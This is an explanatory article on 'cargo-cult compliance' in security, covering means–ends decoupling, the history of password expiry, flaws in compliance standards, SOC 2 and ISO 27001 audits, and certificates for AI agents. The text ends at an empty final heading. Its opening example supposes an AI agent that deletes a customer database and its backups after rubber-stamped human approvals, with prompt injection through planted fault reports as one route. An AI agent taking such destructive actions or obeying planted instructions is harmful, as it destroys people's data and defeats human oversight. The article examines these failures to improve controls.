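# Cargo-cult compliance in AI security

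## What cargo-cult compliance means

Cargo-cult compliance is a failure in security and safety work in which a team faithfully carries out a required measure and passes its inspections but still suffers the harm, because nobody checked whether the measure acts on that harm. For example, a hypothetical company lets an AI agent (a program built on a language model that acts in other systems by itself) repair faults in its servers. Company policy requires a person to approve each action. The agent writes a one-line summary, an employee on the night shift clicks "approve", and a log records the employee's name and the time. The employee handles several hundred requests a shift, cannot see what a command will change, and has had no training on the servers. One night the agent deletes the customer database and its backups, and the log shows an approval for every command, including the deletion.

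In security practice, a control is a measure that an organisation must adopt, or chooses to adopt, to prevent, detect or limit a harm. In this story, the control is the approval step. A control objective is the effect that a control should have on a named harm. Here, the objective is to stop a destructive command before it runs. "A person approves every action" is not an objective, because it only restates the control.

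A threat model is a written account of who or what could harm a system, and by which routes. The company's would include an agent that misreads a fault report, and an outsider who plants text in a fault report that the agent then treats as an instruction (prompt injection). The approval step has the same gap on both routes. The approver needs to know what the command does, but the only information on the screen comes from the agent, which may be acting on a misreading or a planted instruction.

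An audit examines whether an organisation meets stated criteria, using evidence that the organisation supplies or the auditor gathers. If the criterion reads "a person authorises each change", an auditor can sample the log, find a name beside every entry and properly pass the company. Common results of an audit are a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls.

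The same sentence in a policy handbook can have four different realities behind it, and each calls for a different response.

| Situation | In the approval case | Name | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff do not follow the rule | The agent runs unattended at night and nobody approves anything | Policy–practice decoupling | Enforcement |
| Staff follow the rule and it does not work | An employee approves every command and can judge none of them | Means–ends decoupling | A different control, or a redesigned one |
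| Someone forges the evidence | An administrator writes approvals into the log afterwards | Fraud | Investigation |
| Staff follow the rule and it works | The approver sees each command's effects and refuses the harmful ones | Working control | Nothing |

Cargo-cult compliance is means–ends decoupling that goes unnoticed because the people complying do not know, or have stopped asking, how the control should work. A security manager may know that the approval clicks provide no protection, keep them because a customer's contract requires them, and protect the backups by removing the agent's permission to delete them. This is not cargo-cult compliance, because she knows the rule is useless. Stricter enforcement would not help the company in the example, because it already has a perfect record of approvals.

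Fraud is easy to distinguish from cargo-cult compliance because it requires a lie. Critics allege that audit evidence was forged at Delve, a compliance start-up, whereas every line of the approval log is true. Security theatre refers to measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. The term describes an effect on an audience, and the people responsible may know that the measures don't work. The approval log also becomes security theatre once the company shows it to nervous customers, but a control in an internal procedure can be just as ineffective without reassuring anyone.

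Gaming a metric means improving a number in ways that do not serve the goal behind it. If managers had set a target for approval speed, the night shift might have started approving fifty commands with one click, knowing they were doing it to meet the target. Cargo-cult compliance does not require that intent. Gaming can turn into cargo-cult compliance when the people who devised the shortcut leave and their successors mistake the single click for the safeguard.

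### Two kinds of decoupling

The term "decoupling" comes from the sociology of organisations. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why formal departments, programmes and procedures kept spreading even though researchers found that daily work departed from them. They argued that schools, hospitals and firms adopt these structures because the law, the professions and public opinion treat them as proper. Adopting them brings an organisation legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the use of accepted techniques "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", which could also describe much security spending.

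General rules can fit particular work badly. Meyer and Rowan mention a compulsory curriculum that does not suit the pupils, and a conventional treatment that makes little sense for the patient. The organisation could refuse the rule, admit that it does not fit, or promise reform, but any of these would reduce the legitimacy that the rule brought. So it decouples its formal structure from its work. Managers inspect less, goals become vague, and figures on results are no longer visible. People inside and outside the organisation maintain their confidence in it by politely overlooking anomalies.

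Meyer and Rowan's theory is mainly about rules that exist only on paper, but some of their examples involve procedures that people actually follow, whether or not they work. They noted that a large defence contractor may be paid for following agreed procedures even if the product is ineffective. They also wrote that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", and in that example the treatment does take place.

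Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling, a gap between policy and practice and a gap between means and ends. They argued that the usual focus on the first hides the second, which is more common and matters more. As demands for accountability and transparency grew, organisations came under pressure to do what their policies said, even where nobody could trace how the activity led to the goal. Bromley and Powell expected this to complicate internal structures, cause perpetual reform and draw resources away from core goals. In the invented company, this would mean a second approver and a dashboard of approval rates, then a new approval procedure after each incident, while engineers spend time on approvals that they could have spent on the agent's permissions. The claim that means–ends decoupling is more common rests on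 a critical review of earlier research, not a count of cases. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, restated the distinction as one between symbolic adoption and symbolic implementation.

In *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) argues that a gap between means and ends is hard to notice in fields where observers have difficulty seeing what organisations do, working out what causes what, and measuring the result. He studied voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on timber and fish. Concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives get organisations to comply, but the same rigidity works badly in varied and complicated conditions, so a standard-setter who closes the gap between policy and practice may widen the one between means and ends. Wijen's argument is conceptual, and the outcome studies he cites disagree. Some found that the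 standards helped, while others found a modest effect, no effect, or a negative one. Security fits his description of an opaque field fairly well, because success in security means that something did not happen.

Haack and Schoeneborn questioned this extension of the term in their 2014 reply to Wijen, *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* Management researchers have continued to use it. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on them to study how companies' social-responsibility activities affect the environment and society, not only whether companies carry them out.

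### From Feynman's airstrip to security

The phrase "cargo cult" came to AI security from *Cargo Cult Science* (Feynman, 1974), a physicist's speech to the graduating class of the California Institute of Technology. Feynman described people in the South Seas who had seen aeroplanes land with goods during the war and wanted them to come back. They made runways, lit fires along the sides and sat a man in a hut with wooden pieces on his head for headphones. "The form is perfect", Feynman said, but no aeroplanes landed. He was criticizing research, much of it in education and psychology, that followed the outward procedure of science without the effort that scientists must make not to fool themselves.

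Later in the address, Feynman gave an example that suits security controls better than the airstrip does. A researcher named Young, he said, tried in 1937 to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever he released them. The rats instead went to the door where the food had been the time before. Young made the doors look identical, changed the smell after each run and covered the corridor so that the rats could not steer by the lights, but they could still tell which door it was. He finally discovered that they recognised the sound of the floor under their feet, and he set the corridor in sand to prevent this. Later experimenters, by Feynman's account, ignored Young's work and ran their rats as before. Their mazes looked like controlled experiments, and nothing in the procedure would have revealed that they were not.

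Programmers took up the phrase and changed its meaning. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, defines cargo-cult programming as the "ritual inclusion of code or program structures that serve no real purpose". Shirriff (2025), in *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor*, points out that this is the opposite of what Feynman meant. Feynman's false science cannot work, whereas the programmer's code works but the programmer does not understand it. Cargo-cult compliance combines both faults, because the team does not understand its control and the control does not work. It is harder to catch than either. Feynman's islanders could see that no aeroplane had come, but a company may go a year without a breach whether or not its controls work.

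The cargo-cult comparison in security goes back at least to 2012, when Phil Venables, a security executive, recommended Feynman's address on Twitter with the words "Listen to this while thinking of InfoSec". Shostack + Friends Blog shared the recommendation in *Feynman on Cargo Cult Science* (2012). Venables has also called the pattern "ceremonial security", and Meyer and Rowan had earlier used "ceremonial" for rules that organisations adopt for legitimacy. A talk in InfoconDB, an archive of security conferences, traces the phrase "cargo cult" from the Pacific through Feynman and computer science to the reliance on automated security tools and rituals.

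### What is wrong with the story

The airstrip story is mostly wrong as history. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018) traces the term to November 1945, when Norris Mervyn Bird, a colonial resident, used it as a slur in the magazine *Pacific Islands Monthly*. Bird feared that the war, a more liberal colonial government and Christian teaching would unsettle the people of New Guinea. The movements he meant were older than the war. About two decades earlier, people around Vailala in Papua had expected the spirits of their ancestors to return on ghost steamships loaded with goods. Typically, a prophet persuaded a community that the spirits would send cargo in response to social harmony and new rituals, such as dancing, marching and raising flags. "Cargo" often meant manufactured goods and money, but it could also mean salvation, respect or political independence.

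Shirriff read many of the early reports and found that people waited for ships much more often than for aeroplanes. He suspects that the bamboo control tower and the torchlit runway come from *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 film with scenes he believes the makers staged. A cinema eleven miles from Caltech showed it two months before Feynman spoke, though Shirriff admits that he cannot prove Feynman went. The airstrip has some basis in Shirriff's sources, which describe believers who thought they had to clear one for cargo that would arrive from Sydney. They also describe a wartime patrol that found a bamboo "wireless house" 42 feet across, where villagers hoped to receive news of Jesus's return.

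The popular version omits colonial rule. Officials imposed a head tax that islanders could generally pay only by working for Europeans, and they jailed prophets. Mambu, who taught in the 1930s that Europeans were taking goods the islanders' ancestors had made for them, spent six months in prison. By the 1980s, Lindstrom reports, scholars favoured explanations that started from colonial inequality. McDowell (1988), in *A Note on Cargo Cults and Cultural Constructions of Change*, doubted that the category existed at all. She compared it to totemism, which Claude Lévi-Strauss thought anthropologists had created by taking practices out of context. Most anthropologists have since abandoned the term, although a few defend it as useful for comparison. The wartime story is still told, and even the anthropology magazine Sapiens has published an account of chiefs who imitated the troops' rituals after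 the bases closed.

A separate complaint is that the phrase is overused. *Even More Strange Stories of Desire* (Lindstrom, 2013) collects examples from one month of 2009, when a film reviewer used it to criticize a derivative film, a company founder to criticize Europe's technology industry, and a member of parliament in Botswana to criticize a mentality he saw spreading among his own people. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, Shirriff found people applying it to layoffs, microservices and cleaning one's desk. His list also includes key rotation, the regular replacement of cryptographic keys, which limits how long a stolen key stays useful.

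The idea is still usable without the islanders. People copy the visible parts of something that works, leave out the part that makes it work, and never find out. "Means–ends decoupling" is a more exact name and insults nobody, but it also covers the manager who knows that her rule is useless, whereas "cargo cult" implies that people don't know. "Cargo cult" also portrays the people concerned as simple, which is as misleading about offices as it was about Melanesia. On Meyer and Rowan's account, following an empty rule can be sensible because it brings resources and protection from blame. The phrase therefore describes a failure without explaining it. Shirriff finds the phrase vague, but it can be precise if people use it only when they can name the control and the harm, and show that the control does not act on the harm. Anyone who calls an approval step or a key-rotation policy a cargo cult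 should be able to say which attack or accident it fails to stop.

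## How a requirement loses its link to the harm

A security requirement usually begins with a loss that somebody wants to prevent. An analyst works out how the loss could happen, a committee writes a rule, engineers set something up to satisfy the rule, and an auditor looks at the records. Each works from a shorter account of the problem than the one before. The reason for the rule is easy to leave out because nobody needs it to carry out the next step.

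| Step | What passes to the next step | What tends to drop out | Error that can result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The loss to prevent | How bad it is, and for whom | Effort goes into a minor harm |
| Route to the harm | One way the loss could happen | Other routes, and assumptions about the attacker | The control blocks a route that attackers do not use |
| Control objective | The effect the control should have on that route | How large the effect must be | Nobody can tell whether the control succeeds |
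| Written requirement | An action that someone can order and check | The reason, and the conditions under which it holds | The rule outlives its conditions |
| Implementation | A setting, a product or a procedure | How people will react to it | Staff meet the wording and defeat the purpose |
| Evidence | A record that the action took place | Whether the action had any effect | The company keeps a perfect record of a useless action |
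| Verdict | A pass or a fail | Everything the auditor did not examine | Customers take a pass to mean that the harm is unlikely |

An early error survives every later step. If the analyst picked a route that attackers do not use, an auditor cannot find the mistake by checking the rule carefully, because the rule already contains it. Late errors are easier to expose. *How Compliance Compromises Happen* (Strand, 2015) describes an energy company whose routers accepted remote connections without checking who the user was, and gave full control to anyone with the default password. The company hesitated to act because a scanner had rated the problem low severity. It fixed the routers immediately after Strand's team demonstrated the attack.

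Some documents never set a control objective. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, encourages organisations to record hazards, measurements and controls. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) points out that a company can follow the whole framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid, because the framework does not cover that decision.

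### Forced password changes

Many organisations make their staff change their passwords every few months, whether or not the passwords have been compromised. This rule has gone through every step in the table, and enough documents survive to show what it lost in the process.

The harm was a stranger using a military computer under somebody else's name. Brand and Makey (1985), in *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline*, a booklet that became known as the Green Book, described two routes. A thief might learn a password without anyone noticing, and a periodic change would eventually lock the thief out. Or an attacker might guess the password by trying one after another at the login prompt. For guessing, they gave a formula:

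P = (L × R) / S

L is the password's lifetime, R is the number of guesses an attacker can make per unit of time, S is the number of possible passwords, and P is the probability that the attacker guesses the password before it expires. Brand and Makey applied the formula to a real network whose 300-baud connection limited an attacker to about 8.5 guesses a minute, or 12,240 a day. To keep P at one in a million for a password that lasts a year, the system needs about 4.5 trillion possible passwords, which nine random letters provide. A six-month lifetime needs about 2.2 trillion, which still takes nine letters. They remarked that the lifetime was "not the critical factor here" as long as people changed their passwords at least once a year.

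The formula shows that expiry does little against guessing. One extra random letter multiplies S by 26, which lowers P as much as cutting the lifetime from a year to two weeks. Halving the lifetime halves the chance of guessing any one password, but it also gives the attacker twice as many passwords to guess each year, so the chance of a break-in during the year hardly changes. A shorter lifetime mainly limits how long a successful attacker keeps access.

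The control objective therefore came with a number and several conditions. The computer, not the user, was to generate every password. The login system was to slow failed attempts to between one a second and one a minute. Brand and Makey recommended a maximum password lifetime of one year, or less if there were known threats or the formula required it, and left the exact values to local security managers.

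Without these conditions the calculation can produce almost any interval between password changes. In *Password Aging*, a Usenet post, Barry Shein (1988) assumed eight characters from a set of 100 and an attacker who could try 10,000 passwords a second. Trying every password would take 31,709 years. He divided this by 100 for safety, which gave a change every 317 years, and settled on "once per century just to be safe". Shein was joking, and his calculation works only if people choose their characters at random, which they don't.

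*Auditing Password Usage*, by Branstad and Gallegos, recommended that auditors use a new federal password standard to judge whether an organisation's password controls were adequate and whether it conformed to the rules. The standard's ten headings included length, storage and "lifetime". An auditor can check conformance on lifetime just by reading a number from a settings screen, but has to know the reasoning behind the number to judge whether it is adequate.

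By 2017 little of that reasoning was left in some official checklists. A Department of Defense item that STIG Viewer (2017) republishes states that any password "can eventually be cracked", so passwords must be changed at specific intervals. The item still refers to the threat of guessing, but it omits the guess rate, the number of possible passwords and the acceptable risk. A companion item on STIG Viewer (2017) forbids people to reuse an expired password, and it justifies password changes only by the policy itself. The reason it gives is "To meet password policy requirements", and the bad outcome it describes is a password that has not been changed as the policy requires.

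At the implementation step, organisations let people choose their own passwords, and people whose password has expired tend to alter the old one slightly. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether expiry still shuts out a thief who has the old password. Using more than 7,700 accounts, they built an algorithm that starts from the old password and tries the most likely alterations first, such as raising a number by one. About five guesses at a login prompt were enough to get into 17 per cent of the accounts. An attacker who could test guesses against a stolen password file broke 41 per cent within seconds. Expiry hindered the attacker on the remaining accounts, but it often failed at the task it was meant for. Changing the password also does nothing to stop a thief who has already copied the files or set up another way in.

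Whether expiry also does harm is less clear. Critics say that it drives people to weak passwords. *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues, 2018) reports two online surveys in which people whose employers forced them to change passwords did not report doing anything that would make them much less secure. The way they described making new passwords suggested that these were no stronger than the old ones. Surveys depend on honest and accurate answers, but these weaken the claim that expiry makes passwords worse and support the claim that it achieves little. They also found that people come to believe security advice they hear often, even when there is scant evidence for it. *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) reviews research on expiry and other traditional password rules, whose value against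 real attacks was by then in question.

NIST advised against routine password expiry in 2017, and its current guideline forbids it. According to NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, organisations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", but they must force a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised. The FAQ for *NIST Special Publication 800-63* explains that routine changes create a false sense of security, because attackers can apply the same common alterations that users make to their old passwords. Organisations must instead reject passwords on a list of common or stolen ones and limit failed login attempts, which both directly make guessing harder.

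This leaves a gap on the Green Book's other route. If nobody notices that a thief has a password, no evidence will trigger a change, whereas expiry would have forced one anyway. NIST has given up a control that sometimes worked against undetected theft and now depends more on detection. That trade can be reasonable, but making it deliberately requires knowing what the old rule was for.

The old rule has outlasted the advice behind it. Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still believed NIST recommended password expiry. That is one person's account, but the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also required expiry in the 2016 edition of Publication 1075, its security rules for agencies that hold federal tax data. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, found that the IRS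 had copied the relevant section from an old NIST catalogue of controls, which NIST had since updated twice. An agency that followed NIST's newer advice would have broken the IRS rule, and an auditor could properly have marked it down.

### What perfect compliance leaves open

Password expiry was one of 148 issues that Stevens and colleagues found in three standards by assuming that an organisation followed each one perfectly and asking what could still go wrong. Besides Publication 1075, they examined PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's standard, and NERC CIP 007-6, which covers the security of computer systems that run the North American power grid. NIST told them that nobody had intended such documents as audit checklists, but all four compliance experts they consulted had seen auditors use them that way, line by line.

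Six researchers, averaging 14 years of security experience, separately read every line of Publication 1075. They kept an issue only if all six agreed on it. Smaller groups then read the other two standards. The researchers sorted the issues by root cause and asked the experts about 49 of them. An expert could confirm an issue if they had seen it in practice, call it plausible, or reject it.

| | IRS Publication 1075 | PCI DSS | NERC CIP 007-6 | Total |
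|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in the standard | 309 | 851 | 79 | 1,239 |
| Issues found | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |
| – Data vulnerability | 37 | 7 | 1 | 45 |
| – Under-defined process | 27 | 29 | 20 | 76 |
| – Ambiguous specification | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| – Unenforceable control | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Issues put to experts | 20 | 20 | 9 | 49 |
| – Confirmed | 17 | 18 | 1 | 36 |
| – Plausible | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
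| – Rejected | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A data vulnerability is a rule that exposes information when people follow it. Publication 1075 tells technicians how to restore a system from a backup after an attack, but does not tell them to check the backup first, so they may reinstall the attacker's software along with the data.

An under-defined process lacks a necessary instruction. For example, agencies must list the devices on their networks, but nothing requires them to compare this list with the devices that ought to be there, so they could record an intruder's computer as a legitimate machine.

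Readers can interpret an ambiguous specification differently. Publication 1075, for example, calls for a review of access policy every three years or after a "significant change", but doesn't define "significant" or specify who should do the review. Stevens and colleagues observe that a review by a recruiter with no security training would satisfy the wording.

An unenforceable control is one that nobody can apply as written. The same publication requires badge checks and guards wherever people handle tax data, which includes the homes of remote staff.

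Most of these errors occur at the fourth step in the chain, the written requirement. The backup rule was presumably meant to ensure a clean system afterwards, but its text contains only the procedure. Organisations can fill such gaps themselves. New York City's cyber command, which supplied two of the experts, removes the inventory problem with an automatic alarm for any new device on its network, though Publication 1075 doesn't require one.

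The researchers deliberately favoured serious issues, so the figure of 36 out of 49 does not mean that three-quarters of all 148 issues are real. They put forward 25 of the 28 issues they had rated high or extremely high, and drew the other 24 at random from the remaining 120. *How to Hack Compliance* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team approached about 20 people, of whom four experts judged the issues. People who agree to criticise a standard may be readier than most to find fault with it. The researchers argue that the experts would be biased the other way, because their jobs depend on the standards.

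The results also vary by standard. For the power grid, the expert confirmed only one issue in nine and called seven plausible. He had helped to write the standards, and he found it hard to judge this one alone because other documents in the series cover some of its gaps. The New York experts rejected an issue about background checks, one of three that the researchers had rated extremely high, because the city already gathers records from the places where an applicant has lived and worked. The study examined documents from 2014 and 2016 and counted flaws in their wording, but did not measure how often those flaws led to breaches.

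### Whether stricter rules help

Stevens and colleagues suggest more precise rules, with deadlines and a named person responsible for each task. But Wijen, writing about sustainability standards, argues that the strictness that secures compliance can also defeat the goal, because a narrow rule can push a problem somewhere else, a uniform rule will not fit every place, and both stop people from using a better method they have found themselves. Wijen cites Fairtrade's ban on child labour. Small farmers told critics of the scheme that enforcing the ban could reduce a family's income, and with it the children's chances of going to school.

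Wijen expects the same trade-off in health care, finance and several other fields. He doesn't list information security, but password expiry fits his argument closely. It is precise, uniform and easy to check, and the IRS requirement kept agencies from adopting a better practice. On the power grid, NERC enforces the standard and can fine a company up to $1 million a day. The expert who had helped to write the rules told Stevens and colleagues that NERC also fines companies for weaknesses they find and report themselves, which gives them a reason not to look. He added that most operators won't connect a separate system to collect their logs, because it would be another device that an intruder could attack and that could lead to a fine.

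In security, attackers can also read the rules. Smaller power stations have to meet fewer of NERC's requirements, and the same expert believes that attackers can use public information to find those stations and target the controls they may lack. Timber labels may have to deal with producers who cheat, but not with attackers who search the labels for weaknesses.

The study also contains evidence against the idea that heavy penalties generally spoil standards. Stevens and colleagues judged the power-grid standard, which has the heaviest penalties, to be the strongest of the three, and Publication 1075, which has the lightest, to be the weakest. This evidence is weak, however. The power-grid standard has the fewest issues partly because it is short. It has about one issue for every four controls, the same as Publication 1075, while PCI DSS has one for every eighteen. Stevens and colleagues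 also judged the text of the standards, whereas Wijen's claim is about results.

A stronger objection to applying Wijen's argument to security is that 100 of the 148 issues were missing or ambiguous instructions, which more precise wording would improve. Parts of security are also easier to observe than rural poverty. An engineer can restore a backup and inspect it, or try to guess staff members' new passwords from their old ones, as Zhang and colleagues did. Wijen expects a smaller trade-off where people can see what causes what. His argument therefore seems to apply to security rules that prescribe a method without any test of its effect, such as "change passwords every 90 days". It is much weaker against a precise rule about a testable result, such as "a restored system must contain none of the attacker's software". This conclusion rests on a handful of cases, and testing it would require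 data on security incidents under stricter and looser rules.

Outsiders currently have difficulty seeing what organisations do in AI security, which is the problem Wijen describes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, reports that standards have multiplied while organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance. It calls for concrete assessment protocols, which would make behaviour easier to see. But protocols that check only whether companies follow the existing standards will not show which of those standards work.

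### When to follow a rule without knowing the reason

People are often right to follow a rule they cannot explain, because a procedure can protect them without their knowing why it works. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava, a root that feeds many people in the Amazon, can release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Just boiling the root is much quicker, removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness. A cook who tried this would reasonably decide that the other steps were wasted effort, but her family would slowly take in cyanide for years before anyone fell ill. The Portuguese carried cassava to Africa without the Amazonian methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning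 is still a health problem there.

G. K. Chesterton made a related argument in *The Thing* (1929). He imagined a reformer who wants to remove a fence across a road because he sees no use for it, and thought the reformer should first find out why someone built it. An engineer who finds a strange firewall rule should do the same, since an old payment system may depend on it. The argument supports keeping a rule only until someone has found the reason for it. Anyone who has read the Green Book and the later studies knows the reason for the password rule and can decide whether to keep it.

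The division of labour is a more everyday defence. A nurse or an accountant cannot check the mathematics behind encryption, and a company with ten employees cannot write a threat model for each item on a security list. They will usually do better following specialists' rules than their own guesses. If every employee followed only the rules they found convincing, the company could not rely on any of its controls. But this defence works only if a specialist somewhere still knows the reason for a rule and will change the rule when the reason no longer holds. The IRS copied its password expiry rule from a NIST list, and the rule was still in force after NIST's specialists had changed their advice.

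Three circumstances weaken the case for trusting an unexplained rule. The first is a change in the environment. An article in ACM Queue traces many of today's password rules to a time "when access, threats, and targets were different", though it says the Green Book's advice was good in its day. PCI DSS had a similarly outdated requirement, which restricted what CGI scripts, an old way of running programs on web servers, could do with card data. Stevens and colleagues thought the control sound but far too narrow, because many other kinds of program can now reach the same data.

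A rule can also fail while the technology stays the same, because attackers adapt. Cassava does not become more poisonous when a cook learns to grate it, but attackers change their methods in response to a control. Some login systems ask the user to compare two codes and then approve a request on their phone. Attackers learned to send repeated requests until a tired user approved one to stop them. NIST no longer accepts this method, because people may approve without comparing the codes. The user must now transfer a code from one device to the other, which is much harder to do without paying attention. NIST published its reason for the rule alongside it, so later readers can tell when that reason no longer applies.

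Finally, feedback can come too slowly or too rarely to correct the rule. According to Henrich, cassava processing improved without anyone understanding it because families did it differently and, over many generations, people copied those who stayed healthy. Security provides little such feedback, because serious breaches are rare for any one company and their causes often stay secret. A standard that makes every company do the same thing helps auditors, but it also removes the comparisons that could show the rule to be useless.

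Someone who finds a fault in a requirement may have nowhere to report it. Stevens and colleagues contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automatic replies. Two bodies that catalogue software flaws told them that they didn't handle compliance documents. The payment-card council responded and changed a rule that had let companies pass with no protection outside the part of the network that held card data. The researchers expected to wait years for the next revision of the power-grid standard.

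## What an audit tests and what a pass proves

Whether an auditor discovers that a control does nothing depends on what the auditor agreed to examine. In information security, the company being audited decides much of that.

### How SOC 2 and ISO 27001 work

Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* traces SOC 2 to SAS 70, a standard that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued in 1992. Auditors used SAS 70 to report on outside services that could affect a customer's financial statements. Companies later presented these reports as proof of security, although SAS 70 had no list of security criteria and the supplier chose which controls the auditor would see. The AICPA began replacing SAS 70 in 2010, and SOC 2 became the report for security.

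In a SOC 2 examination, the company first writes a description of its system, which sets the boundary of the audit. The report must cover security, and the company chooses whether it also covers availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The AICPA's criteria describe what the company must achieve in each category, such as restricting access to its systems, and the company picks the controls to achieve it. Managers sign a statement that the description is accurate and the controls meet the criteria. The company then pays an independent accounting firm to examine the description and the controls.

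In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months. The auditor interviews staff, watches them work, inspects records and sometimes repeats a control to see if it gives the same result.

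When a control produces thousands of records, the auditor looks at a sample. Suppose that 10 per cent of a company's changes lack an approval and the auditor draws 25 changes at random. The chance that all 25 have approvals is 0.9 to the power of 25, or about 7 per cent. If only 5 per cent of changes lack one, the chance rises to about 28 per cent. Auditors set their own sample sizes, so these figures are illustrative, but they show that sampling is fairly good at finding a rule that staff often ignore. Sampling does not show whether a rule that staff always follow works.

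Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes SOC reports as independent assurance that controls "are suitably designed and operating effectively". The auditor judges the design against general criteria and the company's own commitments to its customers. If the company has promised that a person approves every change, the approval step fulfils that promise. An auditor who took the design question seriously would also ask how the night-shift employee in the first section could stop a destructive command without seeing what it does.

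Under ISO 27001, a company defines the scope of its management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which it handles information security. It assesses its risks, chooses controls to treat them, and compares its choices with the 93 controls listed in an annex to the 2022 edition. In a Statement of Applicability, it records which of the 93 it uses and why it left out the rest. The company then hires a certification body, which should be accredited by a national authority. In the first stage of the audit, the certification body reviews documents. In the second, it interviews staff and samples records to check whether the system runs as described and meets the standard.

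| | SOC 2 Type 1 | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the boundary | The company | The company | The company |
| Who chooses the controls | The company, to meet AICPA criteria | The company, to meet AICPA criteria | The company, from its own risk assessment |
| What the auditor examines | The description and the design of controls | The same, plus samples of controls in operation | Documents, then interviews and samples of records |
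| Period | One date | Usually 3 to 12 months | A three-year certificate with visits at least yearly |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The company | The company | The company |
| What the result asserts | The design is suitable | The design is suitable and the controls operated effectively | The management system conforms to the standard |

Unlike a bare checklist, ISO 27001 requires a company to connect its controls to its risks. But the company makes the connection itself. The auditor checks that the company has a consistent method for assessing risks and has followed it, so a company that has carefully assessed the wrong threats can still conform.

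The audited company can also use its choices to keep problems out of the report. Zeltser writes that software companies have an incentive to leave their weakest processes outside the boundary and to time the observation period to miss known bad months. Controls may also lapse once the report is out, and none of this requires the company to make a false statement.

A SOC 2 report can help a customer notice some of these problems. It lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work as described. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if the exceptions are minor enough. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, and it may exclude the company's suppliers. For reasons like these, the AICPA insists that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, though the market generally treats it as one.

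### What the AI certificates cover

ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the ISO 27001 method to AI. An organisation must set an AI policy, assess the risks and how its systems could affect people, and choose controls. The certificate covers the organisation's management system. The company with the server-repair agent could properly hold one, because ISO 42001 requires a process for deciding how to test and supervise the agent but sets no score the agent must reach.

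AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents themselves. The start-up behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), had raised $15 million (Fortune, 2025) and wants to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents together. Its standard has more than 50 controls. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that they cover risks existing certificates leave out, including prompt injection and unauthorised actions by an agent.

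Sensiba, an accounting firm accredited to do these assessments, describes the procedure in a press release (2026). Before AIUC issues a certificate, an independent auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and AIUC sends the agent thousands of adversarial prompts. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Testing the agent this way is better than sampling an approval log, because an agent that obeys planted instructions can fail the tests.

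Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking the certificate decides which product counts as one and which tools and data the audit will include. Documents alone can satisfy some controls in the Safety and Society domains. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a customer has to ask for the latest quarterly results.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser himself compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose income came from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if an agent they certified caused losses. That is a serious answer, and no SOC 2 auditor has a comparable stake. But the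 incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself, and it gives AIUC no reason to test for harms that its policies exclude.

The accounting firm KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG staff by voice to collect their expertise. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not provide immunity from risks. The certificate covers only that agent, but a client could easily take it as a judgement on all of KPMG's AI.

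In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint assurance offering with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) says it combines the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examinations. The offering is still in a pilot phase, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027, so it has no record to judge yet.

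Combining the examinations makes sense because an agent that resists every hostile prompt can still do damage through a badly protected server. A customer would need to check that both halves of the report cover the same product. If the SOC 2 half excludes the servers that the agent can reach, the combined report gives no evidence that those servers are well protected.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

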